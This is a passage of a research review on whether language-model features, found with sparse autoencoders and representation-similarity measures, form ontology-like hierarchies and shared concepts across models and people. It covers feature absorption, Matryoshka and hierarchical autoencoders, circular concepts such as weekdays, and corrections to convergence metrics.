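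Methods without labels have mostly found groups that people can understand, but the groups vary with the settings. People and AI labellers could interpret all but a small share of the clusters and neurons, which is evidence against the view that models mainly use concepts of their own, to the extent that they can be trusted to notice when a description fits badly. The dependence on settings would be expected if no division is privileged. This evidence is strongest for SAEs, where a new size or random start changes the units although the model stays the same. It is weaker for the features that matter most to GPT-2's predictions, which tended to recur. The argument applies less to neurons, because the model's design fixes those units, though it doesn't make them match the categories in WordNet or SUMO.

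## Whether learned features form hierarchies like an ontology's

In an ontology, every dog is also an animal. If the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) formed the same kind of hierarchy, an "animal" unit would fire whenever a "dog" unit did. Ordinary SAE training discourages this, even when the language model represents both categories well. The lack of a hierarchy among the units may therefore result from how the SAE was trained rather than from how the model represents the categories.

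### How sparsity hides a parent category

Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" by perpendicular directions a and d, each of length 1. The activation for a text about a dog is a + d, and for a text about any other animal it is a alone. A pair of SAE units can describe these activations in two ways.

| | Animal unit fires on | Animal unit adds | Dog unit fires on | Dog unit adds | Units active on a dog text |
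|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy kept | all animals | a | dogs | d | 2 |
| Hierarchy lost | animals except dogs | a | dogs | a + d | 1 |

Both versions rebuild every activation exactly. But suppose training adds a penalty λ for each active unit, and 25% of all texts are about animals, including the 5% about dogs. The average penalty per text is (0.25 + 0.05)λ = 0.30λ for the first version and (0.20 + 0.05)λ = 0.25λ for the second, so training favours the second. In that version, the animal unit is inactive on texts about dogs, and the dog unit represents both "dog" and "animal" there, which is called feature absorption.

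Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the effect its name and proved that the usual penalty, which depends on how strongly units fire, also rewards it. In their proof, the degree of absorption δ runs from 0 to 1. The animal unit detects a − δd and the dog unit adds d + δa. On a dog text, the animal unit fires with strength

(a − δd)·(a + d) = 1 − δ

and the dog unit fires with strength 1, so the total is 2 − δ. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so each step towards absorption lowers the penalty and costs nothing.

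In the proof, the dog unit's output vector can grow longer. If its length has to stay at 1, as in the basic SAE, full absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty, just as using one "blue square" unit instead of separate units for colour and shape does. SAEs that keep only the k strongest units don't have this penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places for another unit. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in those SAEs too.

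The 25% and 5% come from the paper's toy experiment with four made-up features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child.

Every dog in the example is an animal, but the two absorbed units never fire together, so anyone who read them as categories would see "dog" and "animal" as disjoint.

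### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in a real model, because nobody can dispute a word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activations at the word and found the SAE unit closest to the probe. WordNet has no category for words that start with S, but being the word "short" implies starting with S, just as being a dog implies being an animal.

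In one sparse autoencoder (SAE) for layer 3 of Gemma, a unit seemed to detect words that start with S. It fired on most of the tested words but not on "short", although the probe identified the letter there and Gemma could spell the word. A unit for variants of "short" fired instead. The cosine similarity between its output direction and the probe's was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first unit's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

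Switching off the "short" unit affected Gemma's answer far more than switching off any other unit, but it made no significant difference once the researchers had removed the probe's direction from that unit. So the activation encoded the first letter and Gemma used it, but the SAE had put it in a unit that nobody looking for first letters would have chosen. A monitor that relied on the main unit would miss the same words.

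Chanin and colleagues counted a word as a case of absorption if the probe identified its letter, the main units for that letter were all inactive, and a single other unit aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. This makes larger SAEs less useful for comparison with an ontology, since they find more of its narrow categories but leave gaps in more of its broad ones.

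The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the main unit fires weakly or several units act together. It also stops at layer 17, since by layer 18 or so Gemma has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer. The rate for categories of meaning may differ from the rate for first letters. But the incentive exists wherever one feature implies another, and every link in an is-a hierarchy is an implication of this kind.

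### Nested sets of units

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training goal to weaken the incentive. Their SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has to rebuild each activation five times: with its first 2,048 units alone, then with its first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the errors,

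‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ₅‖²

where ĥ₁ uses only the smallest set of units and ĥ₅ uses all of them.

This helps, for example, when the smallest set includes the animal unit but not the dog unit. If the animal unit fires on a dog text, the smallest set leaves out only d, for a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the set leaves out a + d, for a squared error of 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the error on every dog text while reducing the penalty by λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is greater than 1.

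The table compares this SAE with an ordinary one on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 units active on each token.

| Measure | Matryoshka SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Units needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in the activations explained | 70% | 72% |

Some loss of accuracy was to be expected, because absorption uses a limited number of units efficiently. Training also took about 50% longer.

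Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption outside spelling, in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 units, one unit fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 units, the corresponding unit did not fire on "Lily", which had its own unit. A researcher who saw only the second SAE might have concluded that the model did not treat Lily as a girl's name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 units had both a Lily unit and a unit for female names that still fired on "Lily".

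They conclude that absorption is an artefact of the training goal, which seems right, since only the SAE changed and the language model stayed the same. But a Matryoshka SAE is still not an ontology, because it orders its units roughly from general to specific without recording which specific unit belongs under which general one. Its first units are also those that most reduce the error across the training text, which need not be the categories an ontology puts at the top. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting also doesn't guarantee that the most valuable units recur from one training run to the next.

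### A hierarchy built into the autoencoder

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, put the missing links into the design. They started from Park and colleagues' account, in which a child category's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement. In their SAE, every top-level unit has a small SAE of its own, with 16 or 64 sub-units. A sub-unit can fire only if its parent fires, and each parent can have only one active sub-unit at a time. The reconstruction is

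ĥ = the sum of (fⱼdⱼ + rⱼ) over the active top-level units j

where fⱼdⱼ is the parent's contribution and rⱼ is the refinement from its sub-unit.

They trained it on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, recorded while the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. It rebuilt the activations better than an ordinary SAE and showed less absorption on the first-letter test. It also responded more similarly to a passage and its translation. The researchers listed the eight most active units at the end of an English passage and at the end of its French translation, then counted the units that appeared in only one list. The average was 8.4 out of 16, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE.

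The design of this SAE enforces two of an ontology's rules: a child never fires without its parent, and two children of the same parent never fire together. Both rules would hold even if the activations contained no hierarchy, so evidence that the hierarchy is meaningful has to come from what the units respond to.

Only some of the examples are is-a links. One parent unit responds to airports and has a sub-unit for American airports, which are a kind of airport. Another responds to marriage and has sub-units for engagement and divorce, which aren't kinds of marriage. A "Bay Area" unit has a sub-unit for Stanford, which is a place in the Bay Area. These last two units group a topic with its subtopics, which is closer to the headings of an encyclopedia than to WordNet's noun hierarchy. Muchane and colleagues acknowledge that some units remain hard to interpret.

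### Seven requirements, tested on images

Most papers on hierarchical SAEs illustrate their results with hand-picked examples, which makes the designs hard to compare. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) lists seven requirements and gives a way to measure each without human labels.

| Requirement | What it means for "tennis" and its child "tennis racket" |
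|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each unit fires on images that resemble one another |
| Abstractness | The tennis unit fires on a more varied set of images than the racket unit |
| Similar siblings | The children of "tennis" have something in common |
| Implication | When the racket unit fires, the tennis unit fires too |
| Dominance | When both fire, the tennis unit usually fires at least as strongly |
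| Refinement | When the tennis unit fires, at least one of its children often does |
| Correlation | The tennis unit fires more strongly when its strongest child does |

A racket is not a kind of tennis, so these requirements allow looser links than an ontology's is-a relation.

The test covered six types of SAE. The first was an ordinary SAE that keeps only the most strongly active units, and the second (EWG-SAE) divides its units into groups with different sparsity penalties. Two were Matryoshka designs, one with nested sets of units, like Bussmann and colleagues', and one with nested limits on how many units may fire. The fifth, a matching-pursuit SAE, reconstructs an activation in steps, each fitting what the previous steps left over. The sixth was Muchane and colleagues' design.

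Grandien and colleagues used only image data. They trained the SAEs on the outputs of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and on activations for image patches inside Gemma 4, which handles both images and text. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about hierarchies in text.

Only Muchane and colleagues' design comes with explicit links. For the others, the researchers linked a parent to a child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, giving more weight to cases where the child fired more strongly. They also removed very small groups and units with too many children. These are the average results for CLIP, where each SAE had about 6,140 units.

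| Type of SAE | Units in the hierarchy | Units at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 | 80 |
| Grouped (EWG-SAE) | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sets of units | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested limits on active units | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |
| Built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies were thus essentially two levels deep, whereas WordNet's main chain for "dog" has 14 levels. Absorption could explain part of the difference. If an animal unit doesn't activate on dogs, the 90% rule won't link it to a dog unit, even if the network clearly represents dogs as animals.

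The built-in hierarchy did worst on meaning, with units about as coherent as random sets of images. Parent units should fire on more varied images than their children. This would be true half the time by chance, but in this SAE it was almost never true. Grandien and colleagues trace the problem to the child units, many of which respond to no recognisable concept. One parent unit responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. This shows that a child unit can reliably fire with its parent without responding to a recognisable concept. It doesn't refute Muchane and colleagues' results on text, because the version for images had only 361 top-level units and theirs had up to about 16,000.

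As a check, the researchers applied their measures to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose classes come from WordNet. The parent class was more varied than the child in 94% of links. This confirms the measure tracks how specific a class is, but it is weak evidence about WordNet, because a parent class pools its children's images and would usually be more varied even if someone had grouped the children at random.

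Absorption also persisted in a weaker form in all the SAEs with a hierarchy, where many parents fired more weakly as their children fired more strongly, although both still fired. Chanin and colleagues had seen something similar in toy experiments that varied the strength of the parent feature. With parent and child both at full strength, the parent's unit fired at only 0.22, and when the parent feature dropped to 0.75, its unit stopped firing. The Matryoshka designs reduce complete absorption but remain vulnerable to the weaker form. Results were similar for all three networks, so Grandien and colleagues attribute them more to how SAEs are trained than to the representations they are trained on.

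The deepest hierarchy, from the Matryoshka SAE with nested limits, contains some sensible groups. A bird unit has types of bird below it, including chickens, which divide further into roosters, hens and eggs. But angels also appear under birds, probably because of their wings and feathers. A "pool" unit covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, whereas WordNet has separate synsets for the game and the body of water.

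Grandien and colleagues attribute the "pool" group to CLIP's training on images with captions, which brings together pictures described by the same word. If so, the group comes from CLIP rather than from an error by the SAE. Researchers could check this by looking for the group in an SAE trained on DINOv2, which learned from images alone, without captions that use the same word for billiards and swimming.

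### Units that group by kind of text

The largest groups of units in a language model may be unrelated to kinds of things. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied an SAE with about 16,000 units on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and grouped the units by how often they fired in the same block of 256 tokens, without using the units' directions.

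A division into two groups separated the units for computer code and mathematics from those for ordinary English. A division into three also split the English units into a group most active on short messages and dialogue and a group most active on scientific papers. Near the top, SUMO and WordNet instead separate objects from processes or physical things from abstract ones.

Units that fire in the same documents will naturally group by type of document, so the method could hardly have produced anything else. The more informative finding is that the groups also occupy different regions of the activation space. A classifier predicted a unit's group from its direction better than it did from random directions, by 74 standard deviations. This rules out chance, but it doesn't measure how neatly the groups separate. The result resembles Nava and Wyart's work on word counts, in which words that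 appear together also end up with similar vectors. Li and colleagues did not test whether the same directions also reflect WordNet's categories at a finer scale.

They also searched for relations other than is-a. If a model represents "capital of" as a single step, the step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the one from Switzerland to Bern. They found mostly noise among the SAE units. They then looked at activations in Gemma's earliest layer, where the largest differences between words mainly reflected length, which could obscure the relation for a long word like "Switzerland". After they removed such differences, the steps lined up much better. But their method used the known relations to choose which directions to keep, so some improvement was guaranteed.

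### Days, years and colours

Some concepts don't divide into a tree. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts that vary by degree or in a cycle. The days of the week formed a loop. Colours lay on a curved surface, arranged by hue and lightness, and years and temperatures formed smooth shapes.

A simplified version of the loop shows why a tree can't express it. Place the seven days at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. The distance between two days that are j steps apart is

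2 sin(πj/7)

which is 0.87 for neighbours, 1.56 for days two steps apart and 1.95 for days three steps apart. If an ontology lists all seven directly under "day of the week", every pair is equally far apart, so Wednesday is no closer to Thursday than to Saturday. Separating weekdays from the weekend makes things worse in places. Friday is then closer to Monday, three steps away on the circle, than to Saturday, the very next day. Any other way of dividing the days will also separate some neighbours.

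This limit applies to trees, but a formal ontology can also contain other kinds of relations. Seven statements of the form "Thursday comes after Wednesday" would capture the cycle of days. Colours and temperatures are harder because they vary continuously, so an ontology would need to describe them with numbers instead of a list of categories.

To test whether Llama uses these shapes, Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved its activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This supports the view that the model uses the information, but on its own it is weak evidence for a circle, because gradually replacing one separate "day" direction with another would also change the probabilities smoothly. A better test would be to move the activations along the curve from Wednesday towards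 Friday and check that the answer passes through Thursday.

They then trained five types of SAE on the same layer. A circle lies in a plane, so an SAE could represent it with a small, fixed group of units whose strengths depend on the day, or it could give each day its own unit. The SAEs did something in between, spreading each shape over many partly redundant units, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Some of the units for calendar years fired on years with the same final digit, while others carried information about the decade. A researcher who labeled these units one at a time might not notice that together they represent a timeline.

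Bhalla and colleagues blame the mismatch between SAEs, which describe everything with straight directions, and the curved shapes inside the model. This mismatch could also explain part of the instability between training runs, because there are many equally good ways to cover a curve with small patches. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable units cover much the same region in every run, which fits this explanation, although they weren't studying curves.

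### Separating the instrument from the model

Researchers can test SAEs on artificial data whose structure they already know. Bussmann and colleagues generated activations from a small tree of features. An ordinary SAE lost parent features to absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree almost exactly. Bhalla and colleagues mixed together 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Their SAEs represented the shapes compactly when about four units could fire at a time, and less well with more or fewer. An SAE can therefore miss a hierarchy or circle that is present in the data, or find it only at the right setting. These experiments can't establish whether a language model contains either structure.

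Studying which units fire together doesn't settle whether they form a hierarchy either. Bhalla and colleagues group units that fire together more or less often than their individual firing rates would predict. On Llama, this recovered units for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected group for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, units can rarely fire together for several reasons. "Monday" and "Tuesday" may be neighbours on a circle, "cat" and "dog" siblings in a tree, and "animal" and "dog" a parent and child separated by absorption.

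To tell these apart, researchers have to examine the model's activations. For instance, they could train an animal probe on texts that never mention dogs, then apply it to texts where the dog unit fires and the animal unit does not. If the probe detects an animal, and removing the probe's direction changes the model's answers about dogs in the way an ontology predicts, then the model has a hierarchy that the SAE missed. Chanin and colleagues followed much the same steps for the first letter of "short".

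## Whether different models, and people, share the same concepts

If the world divides naturally into categories, learners that start out separately should find the same ones. Researchers have looked for such agreement by comparing models with one another, with people's judgements and with written systems of knowledge. People often treat these comparisons as interchangeable, but good agreement in one doesn't guarantee it in another. For example, two models that both sorted animals by whether they live with people would agree with each other perfectly but disagree with WordNet's main chain of categories for dogs, which groups them with wolves.

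### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event, and a network trained on enough images or enough text will learn a model of the events that produced both. The idea is close to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns how a network arranges all its inputs relative to one another.

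Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose networks have less room to differ.
- Larger networks can express more functions. If a best representation exists, they are more likely to get close to it.
- Training favours simple solutions, which rules out many elaborate alternatives that would fit the data equally well.

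These are reasons to expect networks to share concepts with each other. They are reasons to expect networks to share those concepts with people only if human categories are also the best ones for the networks' tasks.

Huh and colleagues also work out an idealised case, in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. They consider a network that learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together. Under mild conditions, its vectors f end up satisfying

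f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. This is much the same account as the one that derives WordNet's hierarchy from word counts. In the idealised case, the probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, so the two networks end up with the same dot products. Real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", to use an example from the paper.

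### A nearest-neighbour score with five words

Two models' activations may differ in length and have unrelated axes, so one can't compare them number by number. Huh and colleagues instead look at which items lie closest together in each model. If A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i in one model, and B(i) is the same for the other model, the score is the average over all items of

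(number of items in both A(i) and B(i)) / k

Suppose model A groups animals by descent and model B groups them by whether they are pets. The table lists each word's two nearest neighbours, closest first.

| Word | Model A | Model B | Shared when k = 1 | Shared when k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 0 | 2 |
| wolf | dog, lion | lion, dog | 0 | 2 |
| cat | lion, dog | dog, lion | 0 | 2 |
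| lion | cat, wolf | wolf, cat | 0 | 2 |
| pine | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 | 2 |

With k = 1, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. With k = 2, it is 10/10, or 1. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average for n items, which here is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2. So the same two models look unrelated with k = 1 and identical with k = 2, and two models can get a perfect score even if they disagree about every animal's closest relative.

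Huh and colleagues used k = 10 on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the highest score was only 0.16, on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and the maximum is 1. The authors leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

### Corrections for chance and for sample size

Another common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of items in each model. After centring the two tables, K and L, the researcher computes

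CKA = (sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ) / √(sum of Kᵢⱼ² × sum of Lᵢⱼ²)

which is 1 when the tables are proportional. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that even unrelated models score above zero, by an amount that grows roughly as d/n for activations of d numbers and n items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper models. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so they can seem to converge when they don't.

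To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one model many times and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They find the score τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, then replace the original score s with

max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

They applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's quality from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

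Probably the most damaging criticism of the neighbour result comes from Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle, and it is the closest match for both models because the collection contains nothing better. In a collection of millions, the image model's closest match can be a car at the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

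With k = 10, the score for one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million. Pairs of language models, and pairs of image models, still scored 0.35 to 0.62. When k was always 1% of the collection, agreement between image and language models held steady. So text and images lead to similar broad groups but different close neighbours, like the two models in the five-word example. Gröger and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1%, so their surviving result concerns broad groups too. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning, where agreement with image models has levelled off.

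They place the disagreement mainly in the fine structure within categories, but their figures don't clearly support this. When they compared how models rank the distances between pictures in the same category, agreement between image and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between image models. Across all pictures, it was only 51–58%.

A control in *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) raises doubts about CKA between language models as well. Average CKA was 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between models with random weights. Untrained networks can therefore score high, presumably because they have similar designs and read the same input. Usama and Chang also split each trained model at the layer where a probe first predicts whether its answer will be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They did not correct for chance, and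 some of their comparisons used only about 200 problems, so the absolute values may be inflated, but the control still shows that a high score alone is not evidence of shared concepts.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to measures based on how activations vary together. If a network responds to horses, and to cows seen on a dark night, it may represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it may represent a category that includes both. The paper argues that these measures can't distinguish these two possibilities, and recommends studying how a model uses a representation in a task. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that researchers still don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging towards.

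### Matching autoencoder units between models

The measures above compare whole arrangements. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to compare individual features. It used SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and for two generations of Gemma with about two billion parameters each.

They ran both models in a pair on the same text, about 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and matched each unit with the unit in the other model whose activations correlated best with its own. They then discarded matches whose most strongly activating tokens were spaces, punctuation or padding, and matches whose units had no strongly activating token in common. For the main results, they also removed matches in which several units shared a partner.

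Such a match shows only that two units fire on the same tokens. To see whether the units also have similar positions relative to the other units, Lan and colleagues compared their output directions in two ways. SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main axes and measures how well the best-matching combinations of axes correlate. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether units that are far apart in one model have partners that are far apart in the other. Rotating either space does not affect either measure. The table gives SVCCA scores for two pairs of middle layers, with units grouped by lists of keywords.

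| Units for | Pythia: matched | Pythia: shuffled | Gemma: matched | Gemma: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Emotions matched well in both Pythia and Gemma, although the Pythia score comes from only 24 units. Countries had the second-highest score in Pythia, but their score in Gemma was not reliably higher than with shuffled data. RSA scores over all units were much lower than SVCCA scores, so the distances between units matched less well.

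The filtering also biased the results towards agreement, since it kept only units with a strong token in common. Both Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so they are poor examples of independent learners. A missing match is also hard to interpret, because even two SAEs trained on the same model share only some of their units.

### How context moves a concept

Concepts can also be compared by how they shift with context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 models from six families. They put each word w into a neutral prompt, τ₀, and into five others that asked the model to think of the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, associated feelings or general knowledge. If r(w, τ) is the activation for w in prompt τ, the context moves the word by

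φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

Different words moved in quite different directions, and the main direction never accounted for more than 15% of the variation. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. Both correlations were modest, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in size.

Hu and colleagues then used the movements in one model to predict those in another. Suppose "dog" moves much as "horse" and "cow" do in Qwen. The method predicts how "dog" will move in Llama by taking a weighted average of how "horse" and "cow" move there, using weights from Qwen. These predictions were consistently better than ones made with shuffled weights, which were close to useless.

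The words' positions also agreed across models. For most pairs of models, CKA corrected for small samples was above 0.7 at matching depths. Scrambling the contexts lowered the agreement, and the models agreed less with the older word vectors Word2Vec and GloVe than with one another, so simple word counts don't explain all of the agreement. It could still come from richer patterns that the models learned from the same text, and none of these tests measures whether the shared arrangement separates, say, mammals from birds.

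### Agreement with Wikidata

Wikidata is a public knowledge base that stores facts as links between entries, such as a link from Paris to France. Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, compared it with about 20 language models. They used existing algorithms to give each entry a vector, so that linked entries tend to lie close together. They then looked for a rotation and rescaling that would bring the models' vectors for 16,000 common words close to the matching Wikidata vectors, and tested that transformation on 4,000 other words.

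In the best case, with an OpenAI embedding model, the right entry was among the 50 nearest for about 65% of the test words, compared with 1.25% by guessing. Larger models usually did better. The score was lower for places (47%) and people's names (33%). Scores were higher for words with one meaning than for words with four or more, probably because a single vector has to represent all of a word's meanings.

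The paper's title overstates this evidence, and the NeurIPS version has a more cautious title, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*. A word that lands among the 50 nearest of 4,000 entries is only in the right general area, and a large k makes the nearest-neighbour score similarly loose. Wikidata also has many kinds of links, but the test reduces them all to closeness. A model could do well by representing Paris and France as related without representing that Paris is the capital of France.

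### Agreement with people's categories

Wikidata and WordNet contain what their editors decided to write down. Psychologists have asked people directly which things belong to a category and how good an example each one is. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised three classic studies from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They compared the data with the word vectors and inner activations of more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

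One study grouped each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, without using the labels. Agreement between the clusters and the human categories averaged about 0.45 for the input vectors and 0.55 for the best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large scored 0.60, although some of the other models were more than 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as the large models. Recovering these broad categories apparently requires little more than information about which words occur together.

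The models did much worse on typicality. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was closer than the vector for "penguin" to the vector for "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2. BERT had the highest reported correlation among the language models, at 0.38.

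Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from their category's centre)

with β set to 1. A low score is better. I(X; C) is the number of bits that the category reveals about the item, which for N items in categories of sizes n_c is

log₂ N − (1/N) × (sum of n_c log₂ n_c)

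Eight items in two categories of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit of information. Giving each item its own category raises this to 3 bits but reduces the distances within categories to zero. The score balances the information against these distances. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that models are biased towards statistical efficiency, while people keep distinctions that help them reason flexibly.

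This comparison seems unfair to people. The clustering method, k-means, chooses clusters that keep the distances in the formula small. Human categories have no vectors of their own, so anyone scoring them has to use distances in a model's space, which people never tried to minimise. Almost any grouping that didn't come from that space would score worse than the k-means clusters. Scoring one model's clusters in another model's space would be more informative. If those also scored worse, we could conclude little about people from the original comparison.

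### Typicality and uncertain boundaries

The low correlations for typicality may also be partly due to the test, because a model could encode that robins are typical birds without placing "robin" and "bird" close together. In Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments, models were more likely to extend a new property to members that resembled the category, as people are.

Different models also tend to give the same example of a category, and do so more consistently than people. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 short prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and asked for a single word. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. In 28 categories, one word accounted for at least 80% of the answers. Word frequency doesn't explain this, since "potato" is a more common word than "carrot" but made up only 4 of the 828 answers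 for vegetables. The models' answers were more concentrated than lists produced by people in 18 of 20 categories. They largely left out people's usual second answers, such as "orange" for fruit and "tomato" for vegetables.

Other work also finds less variety in models. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared sequences of related items from people and three language models. People made larger jumps in meaning from one item to the next and covered a wider range than the models did.

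Results for unclear cases depend on the subject. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that directions in models' activations reflect what share of people would call an event probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found that models matched people's ratings of emotion in text well for gratitude (correlations of 0.59 to 0.76) but hardly at all for realization (0.05 to 0.18). Agreement was generally better when the wording made the emotion obvious.

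### Agreement between models without an ontology

The oak result also shows models agreeing on something that a written ontology leaves out. WordNet lists oak as one of many kinds of tree and does not rank them, so someone who knew only WordNet could not predict that nearly every model would choose oak.

Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions for pictures from ImageNet, whose classes come from WordNet, and compared how the models internally arranged the captions within a single class. The distances between captions had a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 across models. All pictures in a class have the same label, so the models share distinctions finer than the ontology's.

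Neither case contradicts WordNet, since a model could have all of WordNet's categories and these distinctions as well. But both cases show why agreement between models is not evidence for any particular ontology. In the case of oak, the agreement isn't good evidence of a natural division either. Parikh examined open models at several stages of training and found that they moved most towards the common answers when developers trained them on example responses, so part of the agreement comes from how companies turn models into assistants.

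### Whether shared text explains the agreement

Most language models learn from largely the same web pages, which could explain much of their agreement. Usama and Chang cite evidence that overlap between datasets and tasks causes models' representations to converge. Controls based on word counts can't rule out this explanation, because two models can learn the same complicated pattern from the same page.

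Image models such as DINOv2 are a better test because they learn from pictures without captions, and DINOv2 still shares broad categories with language models. When Koepke and colleagues compared text with video and with sound, they also found broad agreement but different close neighbours. This suggests that some broad categories don't depend on language, though people chose what to photograph and record, and often posted the results on the same internet as the text.

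Colour is a cleaner case because colour similarity can be estimated from photographs, which contain no text to copy. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, then compared the result with arrangements from language models. Both roughly matched how similar the colours look to people. But colour is a small domain, and arranging colours by similarity doesn't determine where blue ends and green begins.

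So far, the broad groups are the best candidates for real divisions in the world that separate learners find. Language models also agree on finer groups, as would be expected if convergence depends on similar data and tasks. An experiment could separate these explanations by training one model on botany and another on cookery. If the cookery model still grouped onions with lilies, as botanists long did, it could not simply have learned the grouping from botanists.

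## What monitoring misses when its categories come from an ontology

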